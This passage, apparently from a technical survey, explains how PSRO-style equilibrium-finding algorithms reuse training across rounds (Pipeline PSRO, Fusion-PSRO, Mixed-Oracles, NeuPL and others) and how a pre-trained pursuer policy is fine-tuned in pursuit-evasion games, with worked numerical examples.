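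Wang and colleagues compared two rules for setting the weights when a new policy joins the population. One gives every policy equal weight, and the other uses each policy's payoffs against the opponent's entire past play. In Leduc poker with exact responses, the payoff-based rule led to lower exploitability. With either kind of error, equal weights did better. They think the payoff-based rule relied too heavily on early, unreliable responses. A meta-solver that does well in tests with exact responses may therefore be a poor choice when training runs are short.

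The most serious risk is that PSRO appears to have converged when it has not. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the restricted equilibrium earns zero against itself, so a new response must earn more than zero against it to count as an improvement. Suppose the best response would earn 0.3, but a learner that starts at −0.9 has reached only −0.05 when training stops. PSRO then finds no improvement, although exploitability is 0.3. This becomes more likely in later rounds because an untrained policy loses more heavily to strong opponents and needs longer to catch up, so a training budget that was enough in round 2 may be too small in round 15.

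Wang and colleagues divide exploitability into what players could gain by switching to other policies in the final populations and what they could gain from policies outside them. The payoff table measures only the first part. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek estimated the second part in their games with continuous movement by training three new responses for each player from different random starting points, with twice the usual training budget, and keeping the best. This makes them less likely to miss an improvement but requires more training from scratch.

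It is also hard to choose a good budget in advance. Smith and colleagues note that users must set it before the run, although one budget may not suit every opponent mixture. To choose their training settings, they tried 300 combinations in each game, first against a random opponent and then against policies from a preliminary PSRO run. The formula R × n × L doesn't include this tuning. Liu, Marris and colleagues note that it is hard to know when to stop training even during a run. A learner that has stopped improving may have found a best response or may only be stuck for a while. Stopping too early adds a weak policy, while stopping too late delays the discovery of strategies that beat the current ones.

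Training each best response from scratch for longer may not help much either. In running-with-scissors, Liu, Marris and colleagues doubled the training in each PSRO round from 100,000 to 200,000 network updates. After seven rounds, the populations were hardly more robust, and a NeuPL population of the same size could still exploit them with half as many updates in total. The comparison covers one game and three runs of each PSRO version, but the result is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which learners that started from random parameters failed against strong opponents however long they trained.

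## How can one round's learning be passed on to the next?

By the end of a round, PSRO has trained new networks and played thousands of games. Ordinary PSRO keeps the networks as policies and the game results as payoffs, but doesn't use either to initialize the next learners. Researchers have tried to reuse partly trained policies, network parameters, action values and recorded games. All these methods work within the PSRO run, without a separate pre-training stage.

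### Starting later rounds early

In ordinary PSRO, a round cannot start until the previous one has finished. Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH), the parallel version that Lanctot and colleagues used in their laser-tag experiment, starts all the rounds at once. Each round has its own worker, a process that trains one policy against a mixture of the policies below it. The fifth worker begins learning while the four policies below it are still poor, so it already has the basic skills by the time they play well.

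*Pipeline PSRO* describes two weaknesses of this design. Users have to choose the number of rounds before training starts, and a large game may need hundreds of workers. With too few rounds, DCH cannot reach an equilibrium. For example, six deterministic policies can't solve the seven-strategy circle from earlier, because its equilibrium uses all seven strategies.

DCH also keeps training every policy until the end. If noise in the payoff estimates makes an early policy switch to a different best response, every later policy then trains against a different mixture and may switch too. In random matrix games, DCH rarely converged unless the learning rate fell on a carefully chosen schedule. It also did not reach low exploitability in Leduc poker.

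Pipeline PSRO instead divides the population into fixed and active policies. A few workers each train one active policy against the restricted equilibrium of the policies below it. When the lowest active policy stops improving, it becomes fixed, and a new active policy is added at the top. The lowest active policy always trains against fixed opponents, as in ordinary PSRO, so the method keeps PSRO's convergence guarantee. The policies above it get a head start by training while some of their opponents are still changing.

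A simple calculation shows why this saves more waiting time than computation. Suppose a response needs T hours of training against its final mixture, and an hour against changing opponents is worth h hours of that training, where h is between 0 and 1. With m workers, each policy spends m − 1 stages in the upper levels and one at the lowest. If each stage lasts s hours, then

s + h(m − 1)s = T, so s = T / [1 + h(m − 1)].

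With four workers and h = 0.5, a new policy is ready every 0.4T hours instead of every T hours. But each policy then takes 1.6T hours of computing, 60% more than with one worker. The speed-up would be fourfold and need no extra computing only if practice against changing opponents were as useful as practice against the final mixture. *Pipeline PSRO* predicts a less than proportional speed-up for the same reason.

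In the experiments, the method converged faster with more workers. It also beat all existing programs at Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game Stratego with hidden pieces and a game tree of about 10⁵⁰ nodes. Those programs could not beat even intermediate human players, so beating them is weak evidence of how close the policies came to an equilibrium.

In these games, the researchers also reduced training by using a single policy that can play from either seat and observes at the start which one it has. This takes one training run per round instead of two, and it was more efficient in practice than keeping two populations.

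Parallel training can also fail because of the choice of opponents. In Rectified PSRO, each learner plays only against policies that it already beats or ties. *Pipeline PSRO* gives a counterexample in which a fourth strategy beats each of rock, paper and scissors by 0.4. With those three in the population, the learner assigned to Rock faces Rock and Scissors half the time each. Rock earns 0.5 against this mixture and the fourth strategy earns only 0.4, so the learner returns Rock again. The other two learners likewise return Paper and Scissors, and the algorithm stops without finding the fourth strategy. Ordinary PSRO would find it, because it earns 0.4 against an equal mixture of all three while the others earn zero.

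### Continuing from earlier parameters

The simplest way to reuse a network is to copy it and keep training. According to *Fusion-PSRO* (Lian, 2024), the PSRO program in the OpenSpiel library does this by default, so some published baselines may not start from random parameters. However, Liu, Marris and colleagues found that copying made populations no harder to exploit in the game running-with-scissors.

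*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* continues training the response from its existing parameters and reuses the weights on the opponent's population. During each round, these weights shift towards policies that do well against the learner, much as in Anytime PSRO, which other researchers developed at about the same time. The program takes the meta-strategy from these weights, so it needs no payoff table.

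When the opponent's population grows from k to k + 1 policies, the program needs a new set of weights. It looks for weights that leave the previous response's average payoff unchanged, and starts from those instead of from 1/(k + 1) each. The method also trains several responses in parallel, as Pipeline PSRO does.

In Kuhn and Leduc poker, Efficient PSRO reached a NashConv similar to that of other PSRO methods. It was more than 50 times as fast and needed less than a tenth as many games as the methods that don't train in parallel. However, skipping the payoff table can explain the whole saving in games:

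- Training 100 policies for 10,000 games each takes 1 million games.
- Filling a 100-by-100 payoff table at 1,000 games per entry takes 10 million.

The poker results don't show whether continuing from old parameters helped. A method that trained every response from scratch but needed no table would also use about 1 million games instead of 11 million, and the gain in speed comes partly from parallel training.

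### Merging several policies into a starting point

A copied policy may be too specialised against the opponents it trained on. Lian therefore starts each response from an average of several earlier policies. The program selects the policies with the highest probabilities in the player's own restricted equilibrium, always at least two. If policy j has probability pⱼ and parameters θⱼ, the new network starts from

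θ = Σ λⱼθⱼ, where λⱼ = exp(pⱼ) / Σ exp(pₘ).

Both sums run over the selected policies. The exponentials make the weights more equal than the probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give weights of about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. If the equilibrium always plays one policy and the program merges that policy with one that has probability zero, the unused policy still gets 27% of the weight.

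Averaging parameters takes very little compute, but it is not the same as averaging behaviour. Suppose a tiny network outputs the product of its two parameters. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Averaging works best when the networks have similar parameters, which Lian lists as a limitation. Even a perfect average of behaviour would mix the policies at every move, which can be much worse than following one of them for the whole game.

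Lian argues that a merged policy's starting payoff is at least as high as any single earlier policy's, assuming the earlier policies have similar parameters and are weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. But at a restricted equilibrium, every policy with positive probability earns the same payoff against the opponent's mixture. Copying any one of them would give the same starting payoff, so the benefit of merging has to come from faster or better learning afterwards.

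The experiments suggest such a benefit. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, Lian compared training that started from merged policies, copied policies, and three kinds of random parameters. In rounds 71 to 80 of a run with diversity rewards, the merged and copied policies started with higher rewards than the random ones. The merged policies then converged in nearly half as many games as the others and finished with the highest rewards.

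Merging also lowered the exploitability of ordinary PSRO and of PSD-PSRO, the method that rewards new behaviour, in both Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. Each response trained on 20,000 samples in Leduc and 200,000 in Liar's Dice. The results are sensitive to how many policies are merged, and Lian did not test larger games.

### Combining action values

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms store what they learn as action values. An action value, written Q(s, a), estimates the total reward from taking action a in situation s and playing well afterwards. Smith and colleagues developed two methods that combine these estimates across rounds.

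In Mixed-Oracles, each player trains only against the opponent's newest policy and keeps the action values learned against all the earlier ones. If σ is the opponent's meta-strategy, the program then constructs a response to the whole mixture by averaging:

Q(s, a; σ) = σ(1) Q₁(s, a) + … + σ(k) Qₖ(s, a).

Qⱼ contains the values learned against the opponent's policy j. The new policy takes the action with the highest weighted average value and joins the population without any training against the mixture. If the next meta-strategy gives the same opponents different weights, the program only has to recompute the average.

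In a game with a single move, this gives an exact best response if the values are exact. In longer games it may not, because each set of values is computed as if the player knew the opponent's policy. Suppose a fugitive can take a side street worth 0.5 for certain, or a main road that later offers a bridge and a tunnel. The police have two equally likely policies, one that guards the bridge and one that guards the tunnel, and the fugitive can't tell which is in use. The open crossing is worth 1 and the guarded one −1.

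Against either police policy alone, the main road is worth 1, because the fugitive would know which crossing to use. The average is therefore also 1, and the constructed policy takes the main road. But the fugitive actually has to guess which crossing to use, so the main road is worth 0 and the side street would have been better. The general method can update the weights as the game reveals more about the opponent, but Smith and colleagues kept them fixed in their experiments.

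Experiments compared Mixed-Oracles with PSRO on Leduc poker and Gathering, a grid game in which players compete for apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby. Solution quality was measured by how much players could gain by switching to other policies from the same run or to a set of held-out policies, which gives a lower bound on NashConv. On a small Gathering map, Mixed-Oracles converged in about half as many rounds as PSRO and a quarter as many training steps, and the possible gains were about 30% lower. In Leduc, it found a solution of similar quality to PSRO's in far fewer steps.

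Part of this saving came from budgets that Smith and colleagues set in advance. Their search for good training settings led to these choices:

| Game | Steps against one opponent | Steps against a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Gathering, small map | 1 million | 2.2 million |

Smith and colleagues gave Mixed-Oracles smaller training budgets than PSRO, so each of its responses in Leduc received 33 times less training than a PSRO response. They also ran the methods with identical settings on the small Gathering map, where the new methods still found solutions at least as good as PSRO's in fewer steps.

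*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* reports a much worse result for Mixed-Oracles. The method ended further from equilibrium than simple self-play in a random matrix game with 120 strategies, and also did badly on a table of 888 policies for the video game StarCraft II. The researchers suspect that combining policies reduces exploration. But with exact action values, Mixed-Oracles would be identical to double oracle in a matrix game, so the failure probably comes from how the experiment learned or combined the responses, and may not apply to other versions.

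### Training against a combined opponent

Mixed-Opponents averages the action values of the opponent's policies to create a single new opponent, which takes the action with the highest average value. The learner trains only against this new opponent, which can take actions that none of the original policies would choose.

Smith and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. The first player has two policies. One plays paper 30% of the time and scissors 70%, and the other plays rock 40% and paper 60%. The second player's best responses are Rock and Paper, and the restricted equilibrium plays them with probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48. The table shows the second player's action values, counting a win as 1 and a tie as ½:

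| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values behind the Rock policy | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Values behind the Paper policy | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Weighted average | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Scissors is a good choice against both of the first player's policies but never the best, so the restricted equilibrium leaves it out. The combined opponent always plays Scissors, so the best response is Rock. After adding Rock, the first player can mix their policies to play all three options equally often, which is the equilibrium of the full game. Ordinary PSRO would add Paper instead, and no mixture would then reach that equilibrium.

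Rock is still a poor response to the actual meta-strategy, since it ties with Rock and loses to Paper. PSRO's convergence argument therefore doesn't cover this method. A best response to the combined opponent may not improve on the restricted equilibrium, and its failure to do so doesn't show that no strategy can exploit that equilibrium.

After 25 rounds of Gathering, players could gain about half as much by switching strategies under Mixed-Opponents as under PSRO, and the Mixed-Opponents solution kept improving after PSRO's had stopped. In Leduc poker, Mixed-Opponents reached a similar solution to PSRO's in far fewer steps, again with the smaller training budget. It also works with more than two players, and in a three-player version of Gathering it matched PSRO in half the time.

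### One network for the whole population

NeuPL, the method of Liu, Marris and colleagues, stores every policy in the same network. The network takes as input the player's observations and a list of weights that describes a mixture of opponents. It acts as the best response to policy 1 if the list puts all the weight on that policy, or as the response to an even mixture of policies 1 and 2 if the list puts half the weight on each. A population of ten policies therefore consists of one set of parameters and ten lists.

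During training, the program repeatedly picks one of these policies, draws an opponent from that policy's mixture and updates the shared parameters. Anything one policy learns about the rules can then help the others. The meta-solver also updates the lists of weights as payoffs change. But because the policies share parameters, training a later one can change an earlier one. Earlier policies therefore have to keep training, and their opponents never become completely fixed.

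In the Goofspiel comparison by Zhang and colleagues, NeuPL's best version finished ahead of ordinary PSRO but well behind Global PSRO.

*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea with a method called Simplex-NeuPL, which also trains the network against randomly chosen mixtures of the population. The user can then enter the weights of a new mixture of the same policies and get a response without another training run. The weights give the network the starting probability of each opponent, and its memory lets it revise those probabilities during the game. The fugitive in the earlier example could then account for not knowing which crossing was open.

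In a game where the researchers could compute best responses exactly, the network earned close to the highest possible payoff against arbitrary mixtures. Practising against random mixtures also helped it discover better policies. But the training covers only mixtures of policies already in the population, so a new opponent policy requires more training. The network also has to learn responses to many mixtures that PSRO may never use.

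### Learning a model of the game

The rules of the game stay the same in every round, so a model of them remains useful when the opponents change. In *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2023) train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what happens after each combination of the players' actions. A learner can then practise both in the world model and in the real game.

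PSRO's growing populations produce a wider variety of games for the world model to learn from, and the model lets new responses train with fewer real games. In games with hidden information that were not zero-sum, Smith and Wellman's method found more stable solutions than PSRO with substantially fewer real games.

A learner that trains on a learned model of the game may discover moves that work only because the model is wrong. Bighashdel and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on sharing experience between players, note that the benefit depends heavily on the model's quality. They add that retraining each response takes as much computation as before, because the learner still needs many updates to its network. A learned model helps little in poker, where a program can simulate the exact rules with very little computation, and is more useful when each real game is slow or expensive.

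### Training both players on the same games

Joint Experience Best Response, a method by Bighashdel and colleagues, avoids a different kind of repetition by training both players' responses on the same games. In ordinary PSRO, each player's learner plays its own set of games against the other player's meta-strategy. The new method instead records one set in which both players follow their meta-strategies. With n players, R rounds and L game steps per response, this reduces the total number of game steps from R × n × L to R × L.

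The recorded games show how the opponent behaves, but the learner's own moves come from its current meta-strategy. If that meta-strategy rarely or never takes a useful action, the data contains little information about that action. This problem is called distribution shift. In the four-strategy game from earlier, when both populations contain only Rock, every recorded game is Rock against Rock, so training on these games can't show that Paper would win.

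Offline reinforcement learning is learning from a fixed set of records. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) found a similar difficulty in Leduc poker, using datasets of 10,000 games each. When a dataset covered only part of the game, an equilibrium computed from it had a high NashConv in the full game.

Bighashdel and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **A conservative rule.** The new policy copies the meta-strategy wherever the data contains too few examples of an action. This prevents it from doing worse than the meta-strategy, apart from estimation errors, but it also limits improvement. In the Rock example, the rule would return Rock again.
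- **Exploration.** While collecting data, each player sometimes takes an action from another source, with probability δ at each decision. Random exploration chooses any action with equal probability, while targeted exploration follows the response currently in training. In the Rock example, random exploration with δ = 0.1 would make a player choose Paper in 2.5% of games.
- **Occasional separate training.** Every k-th round uses ordinary PSRO training, with a separate set of games for each player.

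Exploration changes the opponent that the learner trains against. Bighashdel and colleagues state that if payoffs span a range R and each response is within ε of the best payoff against the altered opponent, the final result is an (ε + 2Rδ)-equilibrium. In Leduc, where payoffs range from −13 to 13 chips, the second term is 5.2 chips when δ = 0.1. When δ = 0.5, it equals the full payoff range, so the bound guarantees nothing.

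The bound is also too optimistic for games with several decisions, because the proof uses the change in behaviour at one decision as if it were the change over the whole game. A player who explores with probability 0.1 at each of four decisions will explore at least once in 34% of games.

In Kuhn poker, training on shared games worked almost as well as ordinary PSRO even without a remedy, because the data covered every situation. Leduc was harder. The table shows the results after 100 rounds:

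| Method | Total training games | Result in Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 2 million | Lowest NashConv |
| Shared games alone | 1 million | Levelled off at a much higher NashConv |
| Conservative rule | 1 million | Better, but still far behind PSRO |
| Random exploration, δ = 0.1 | 1 million | Moderate improvement |
| Targeted exploration, δ = 0.5 | 1 million | Close to PSRO |
| Targeted exploration, separate training every tenth round | 1.1 million | About equal to PSRO |

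The methods' lowest NashConv values ranged from roughly 0.5 to 2.25, so even the best methods were some way from equilibrium. The conservative rule had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers tried a range of thresholds in every round and kept the best. Random exploration did worse than no exploration when δ was above 0.4, while targeted exploration worked best at a δ of about 0.5, where the bound is useless.

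Targeted exploration probably works better because it collects data in the situations the new response will reach. Bighashdel and colleagues suggest that it also lets each learner prepare for the opponent's next policy. This could explain why targeted exploration reduced NashConv faster than ordinary PSRO in the early rounds. It also did almost as well as PSRO in three games with continuous movement, where shared games alone did worse.

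These totals exclude the games needed for the payoff table. At 1,000 games per entry, as in the Efficient PSRO experiments, a table for two populations of 100 policies each requires 10 million games. Sharing the training games would then reduce the total from 12 million to 11 million. The saving is close to half only when payoffs take little computation or training takes most of the games.

### Choosing what to reuse

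| Method | What it reuses | Main saving | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Cognitive Hierarchies | Practice against unfinished opponents | Waiting time | Too few rounds, or changes that spread through all later policies |
| Pipeline PSRO | Practice against unfinished opponents | Waiting time | More total computation |
| Efficient PSRO | The response's parameters and the opponent's weights | Payoff simulation and waiting time | The response may stay too close to its old behaviour |
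| Fusion-PSRO | An average of several policies' parameters | Training games per response | Averaging very different networks can destroy their skills |
| Mixed-Oracles | Action values against earlier opponents | Training against old opponents | Values assume that the player knows the opponent's policy |
| Mixed-Opponents | The opponents' action values | Training games and sometimes rounds | The new policy may lose to the actual meta-strategy |
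| NeuPL | Parameters shared by all policies | Relearning of basic skills | Training one policy can change another |
| Simplex-NeuPL | Shared parameters and practice against many mixtures | New training runs for new mixtures | No preparation for policies outside the population |
| Co-learned world model | Predictions of how the game works | Real games | Policies may exploit the model's errors |
| Joint Experience Best Response | One set of games for all players | Half the training games with two players | The data may omit useful actions |

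Some of these methods are easy to combine. Fusion-PSRO changes only the starting parameters, so it can be added to most other versions of PSRO. Smith and colleagues suggest running their methods in parallel, as Pipeline PSRO does. But the savings would not simply multiply. For example, if a merged policy already has the basic skills, it gains less from practice against unfinished opponents.

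## How does PSRO with a pre-trained base policy work?

Another way to avoid relearning basic skills is to teach them to a base policy before the first round and start every later best response as a copy of it. Li and colleagues developed this method in their 2023 paper on pursuit-evasion games, in which police units chase a fugitive through a network of streets. To their knowledge, it was the first equilibrium-finding algorithm to use pre-training and fine-tuning without data from human players. Only the police have a base policy, because the fugitive's best responses can be found without training a neural network.

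### The pursuit-evasion game

The game takes place on a graph whose vertices are junctions and whose edges are streets. Some junctions are exits. One player, the evader, tries to reach an exit. The other player controls a team of pursuers. Both sides start at given junctions, and at each step the evader and all the pursuers simultaneously move to neighbouring junctions.

The pursuers win if one of them reaches the evader's junction or if the time limit runs out. The evader wins by reaching an exit first. In a study of several algorithms for these games, Zhuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GraphChase*, justify the time limit by noting that the police can eventually block every exit. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the evader escapes with probability q, the pursuers' expected payoff is

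(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

A payoff of 0.9 therefore means that the evader escapes in 5% of games.

A tracking device shows the pursuers where the evader is, but not which way it is about to move. The evader knows where the pursuers start but can't see them afterwards. This assumption favours the pursuers, and *GraphChase* also supports a more cautious version in which the evader can see them.

Both sides may still need to randomise. In one of the small grids in *GraphChase*, the pursuers can always reach two of the exits in time. The other two exits are equally good for the evader, and only one pursuer can reach either of them in time. That pursuer has to choose one before it can tell from the evader's route which exit the evader is heading for. At equilibrium, both players choose each of these two exits with equal probability, so the evader is caught half the time and the value of the game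 is 0.

### Reducing the evader's policy to a choice of exit

An evader who sees nothing during the chase can choose all its moves in advance, so each of its deterministic policies is a route. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Li and colleagues let the evader choose only an exit, and the program then samples a route to it. They call the choices of exit "high-level actions".

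With k exits, an evader policy is now a list of k probabilities, and so is a mixture of such policies. Suppose one policy always goes north, another goes north or south with equal probability, and the meta-strategy gives each a weight of ½. The evader then goes north in 75% of games and south in 25%. Even if the evader's population contains 20 policies, the pursuers train against a single distribution over exits.

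In *Grasper*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, Li, Černý and colleagues (2024) limit the evader to shortest routes. They argue that an evader without information loses little by committing to a route, and that the shortest route is the worst case for the pursuers. The first claim is sound, but the second isn't always true, because the pursuers can see the evader move. Suppose the shortest route to the north exit turns off the main road at once, while a slightly longer one first follows the road towards the east exit. The longer route may be safer because it hides the evader's destination for longer. An evader who can take any route may therefore be able to exploit an equilibrium of the simplified game.

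### What the pursuers' network receives

Li and colleagues' policy takes as input only the current positions of all players and the number of steps left. Using the whole history of the chase would make the input grow at every step. They argue that leaving out the history loses nothing, because the next positions depend only on the current positions and the players' moves.

That is true of the rules, but the evader's past route can also be evidence of where it is heading. Whether this evidence matters depends on how the program samples routes. Suppose it picks one of the shortest routes to the chosen exit, all with equal probability. Let N(e) be the number of shortest routes from the start to exit e, and c(v, e) the number of ways to complete such a route from junction v. The probability that the evader reaches v by one particular sequence of streets is then

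c(v, e) / N(e),

whichever sequence it is. The evader's current junction therefore contains all the available evidence about its destination. If the program used one fixed route for each exit instead, two routes might meet at a junction and separate again later, and only the history would tell them apart. In Li and colleagues' tests, current positions worked at least as well as the history.

The network also needs a useful description of each junction. Junctions 57 and 58 may be at opposite ends of the city, so a junction's number doesn't indicate where it is on the map. LINE (large-scale information network embedding) gives each junction a list of numbers, called its embedding. Junctions that are directly connected or share many neighbours get similar embeddings.

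Exits matter more than other junctions in this game, so Li and colleagues add a term to LINE's training objective. Let Dᵢ be the list of shortest distances from junction i to each exit, and uᵢ the embedding of junction i. The program compares the distances of two junctions with

f(i, j) = Dᵢ · Dⱼ / (|Dᵢ| |Dⱼ|),

the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It compares their embeddings with

p(i, j) = 1 / [1 + exp(−uᵢ · uⱼ)].

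The new term, which training makes as small as possible, is

−Σ f(i, j) log p(i, j),

summed over pairs of junctions. If f is high, the term strongly rewards similar embeddings, even for junctions in different parts of the map.

For example, on a map with three exits, junctions with distances (1, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 1) have an f of 0.69 because they are close to different exits. Junctions with distances (1, 5, 5) and (2, 10, 10) have an f of 1, the highest possible, although the second is twice as far from every exit. The cosine compares only the proportions between distances, so the network has to learn from LINE's other terms, or from playing, that the first junction is much closer to the exits.

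The added term never pushes embeddings apart, because f is never negative. Programs commonly address this with negative sampling, which makes the embeddings of randomly chosen pairs less alike. The *GraphChase* settings for a 7-by-7 grid use five negative samples and give each junction an embedding of 16 numbers, so representing the positions of four pursuers and one evader takes 80 numbers.

### Pre-training against many evaders

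Against an evader with fixed exit probabilities, finding the pursuers' best response is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, or task. Different probabilities give different tasks. Li and colleagues create tasks by drawing random distributions over the exits, then train one network on all of them, an approach known as multi-task reinforcement learning. Each pass of pre-training has four steps:

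1. Draw several random distributions over the exits.
2. Play games between the current pursuer policy and an evader with each distribution.
3. Put all these games in one pool and use them to update the policy.
4. Empty the pool.

In the *GraphChase* settings for the 7-by-7 grid, pre-training runs for 40 passes. Each pass uses 30 tasks with 20 games per task, so pre-training takes 24,000 games in total.

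The network doesn't receive the evader's exit probabilities as an input, so it can't prepare a separate response to each distribution. Its average payoff over the tasks is the same as its payoff against a single evader with the average probabilities:

average of u(π, σ) = u(π, average of σ).

If the random draws treat all exits alike, this average evader chooses each exit equally often. Pre-training on many random distributions therefore has the same objective as training against an evader who picks an exit uniformly at random. Varying the tasks changes how often each exit appears in a particular pool, but not this objective. Simplex-NeuPL, by contrast, gives the mixture's weights to the network, so the network can learn a different response to each mixture.

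A single policy can still be useful against many evaders because the pursuers can watch the evader move. The policy can learn to cover several exits at first and close in once the evader's direction becomes clear.

Li and colleagues also tried meta-learning, which looks for parameters that improve quickly with a little further training, but it took longer to pre-train. In *Grasper*, Li and colleagues address a different problem. Pursuers who start by moving at random rarely catch anyone, so they learn slowly. During pre-training, the program has access to the evader's chosen exit, so it can use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find moves for the pursuers. An extra training term then draws the policy towards these moves.

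### PPO and MAPPO

The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected payoff from each state. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than the critic estimated, and less likely if the result was worse.

A large update based on a small number of games could ruin a good policy, so PPO limits how far each update can go. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the critic expected. PPO maximises the average of

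min[rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A],

where "clip" replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of the range. *GraphChase* sets ε to 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.5, PPO gains nothing by raising it above 0.6 in the same update. If a bad action had a probability of 0.5, PPO gains nothing by lowering it below 0.4.

PPO learns from games that the current policy has just played, which is why pre-training empties the pool after each pass.

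Ordinary PPO works poorly for large teams because it has to choose among all combinations of the pursuers' moves. Eight pursuers that can each move in four directions have 65,536 combinations. Li and colleagues therefore use PPO for teams of two and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) for larger teams.

With MAPPO, each pursuer chooses its own move, so a team of eight makes eight choices among four directions. During training, a shared critic evaluates the whole team's position. In *Grasper*, all pursuers share one policy network, which takes each pursuer's identity number as input so that pursuers can behave differently in the same position.

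When a team has to randomise, its members can find it harder to coordinate if they choose separately. Suppose two pursuers should go north together in half of all games and south together in the other half. If each picks a direction independently at random, they will split up half the time. PSRO avoids this if one policy in the population sends both north and another sends both south, because the team follows one policy for the whole game.

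### Fine-tuning in every round

PSRO begins after pre-training. The pursuers' population starts with the base policy, and the evader's starts with a random policy. Each round then has these steps:

1. Find the evader's best response to the pursuers' current meta-strategy.
2. Copy the base policy to create the pursuers' new policy.
3. Train this copy for a few games against the evader's meta-strategy, with the same algorithm as in pre-training but a lower learning rate.
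4. Add both new policies to their populations and finish the round as in ordinary PSRO.

The learning rate sets how much each update changes the network's parameters. A lower rate makes the copy less likely to lose its general skills while it adapts to one mixture.

Each new best response starts as a copy of the base policy rather than of the last response, which may be too specialised against the previous mixture. Restarting also prevents mistakes in one round from carrying over to the next. But it also discards useful skills learned during fine-tuning, and the base policy never improves during the run. Li and colleagues don't compare restarting with continuing from the last response.

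The number of games used to fine-tune each response varies widely. The *GraphChase* settings use 630 batches of eight games, or 5,040 games per response. Over 20 rounds, fine-tuning takes about 101,000 games, roughly four times as many as pre-training. *Grasper* uses only ten games per response, but its pre-training takes 20 million games because it trains one system for many different chases.

### Finding the evader's best response

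The evader doesn't need a neural network. For each exit, the program plays many games in which the evader heads for that exit and the pursuers follow their meta-strategy. It then averages the results to estimate the exit's value to the evader.

With 10,000 games per exit, as in the *GraphChase* settings, each estimate is within 0.03 of the true value with 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, so the program is unlikely to miss a much better exit. With four exits, the estimates take 40,000 games per round, about eight times as many as fine-tuning, but require no network updates.

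The same estimates measure how well the pursuers are doing. If the best exit gives the evader a payoff of 0.2, the pursuers' meta-strategy guarantees them at least −0.2, whichever exit the evader chooses. Li and colleagues call this figure the pursuers' worst-case utility and use it to compare methods.

An exact best response always goes to the exit with the highest value. Li and colleagues say only that the evader's response depends on these values. In *Grasper*, the evader uses a softmax rule, choosing exit i with probability proportional to exp(vᵢ), where vᵢ is the exit's value. If the values are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, the evader chooses the best exit only 43% of the time and earns about −0.03 on average, whereas always choosing that exit would earn 0.2.

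Without further scaling, the rule can never give any of three exits a probability above 79% or below 6%. No mixture of such responses can therefore give an exit zero probability, even if the pursuers always catch the evader there. As a result, PSRO's convergence guarantee doesn't cover this version.

### Two rounds on a map with three exits

An invented map with north, east and south exits shows how the loop works. Suppose the evader always goes to the exit with the highest value, the meta-solver returns a Nash equilibrium, and the pursuers' policies catch the evader with these probabilities:

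| Pursuers' policy | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Response from round 1 | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Response from round 2 | 40% | 30% | 90% |

Each row adds up to 160%. Suppose no policy can exceed this total, because the team is too small to cover every exit well. Fine-tuning can then improve the odds at one exit only by making them worse at another.

The evader's random starting policy chooses north with probability 0.5, east with 0.1 and south with 0.4. The base policy catches this evader in 0.5 × 60% + 0.1 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% of games.

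In round 1, the south exit is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the evader against the base policy, and the other two exits are each worth −0.2, so the evader's best response is always to go south. Meanwhile, a copy of the base policy trains against the evader's random starting policy. It learns to guard the north and south exits and largely ignores the east exit, which this evader rarely uses. It catches the evader in 66% of games.

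The restricted game now has two policies on each side. The new pursuer policy does better than the base policy against both evader policies, so the pursuers' meta-strategy is to use it every time. Against the new pursuer policy, the evader does better by always going south than by using its starting policy, so its meta-strategy is to go south every time. It is then caught 60% of the time.

In **round 2**, the program evaluates the exits again, against the pursuers' response from round 1. The east exit is now worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the evader adds a policy that always goes east. The pursuers train a new policy against an evader who always goes south. They start from the base policy, which catches this evader 40% of the time, even though their round 1 response catches it 60% of the time. Fine-tuning raises the new policy's catch rate to 90%.

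With three policies on each side, the probabilities of capture are as follows:

| Pursuers' policy | Starting evader policy | Always south | Always east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 52% | 40% | 60% |
| Response from round 1 | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Response from round 2 | 59% | 90% | 30% |

Suppose the pursuers use the base policy with probability p and the response from round 2 otherwise. They catch an evader who goes south with probability 0.4p + 0.9(1 − p), and one who goes east with probability 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p). Both probabilities equal 52.5% when p = 3/4. The evader's equilibrium mixture goes south with probability 3/8 and east with probability 5/8, and the response from round 1 does worse against this mixture than the other two policies do. In round 3, another copy of the base policy would train against this mixture.

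As in the four-strategy game, the pursuers' guaranteed chance of a capture fell at first, from 40% with the base policy to 20% after round 1, then rose to 52.5% after round 2. It can never exceed 160% / 3, or about 53.3%, because an evader who chooses exits uniformly limits any policy to that average.

### What the method assumes about opponents

Li and colleagues assume that the tasks in PSRO resemble the random tasks used in pre-training. In their version of the game, every evader policy is a distribution over the same exits, so PSRO can't produce a completely new kind of opponent, but it can produce distributions far from the average one, such as an evader who always goes south. Against this evader, the base policy in the example succeeds 40% of the time and a fine-tuned response 90%.

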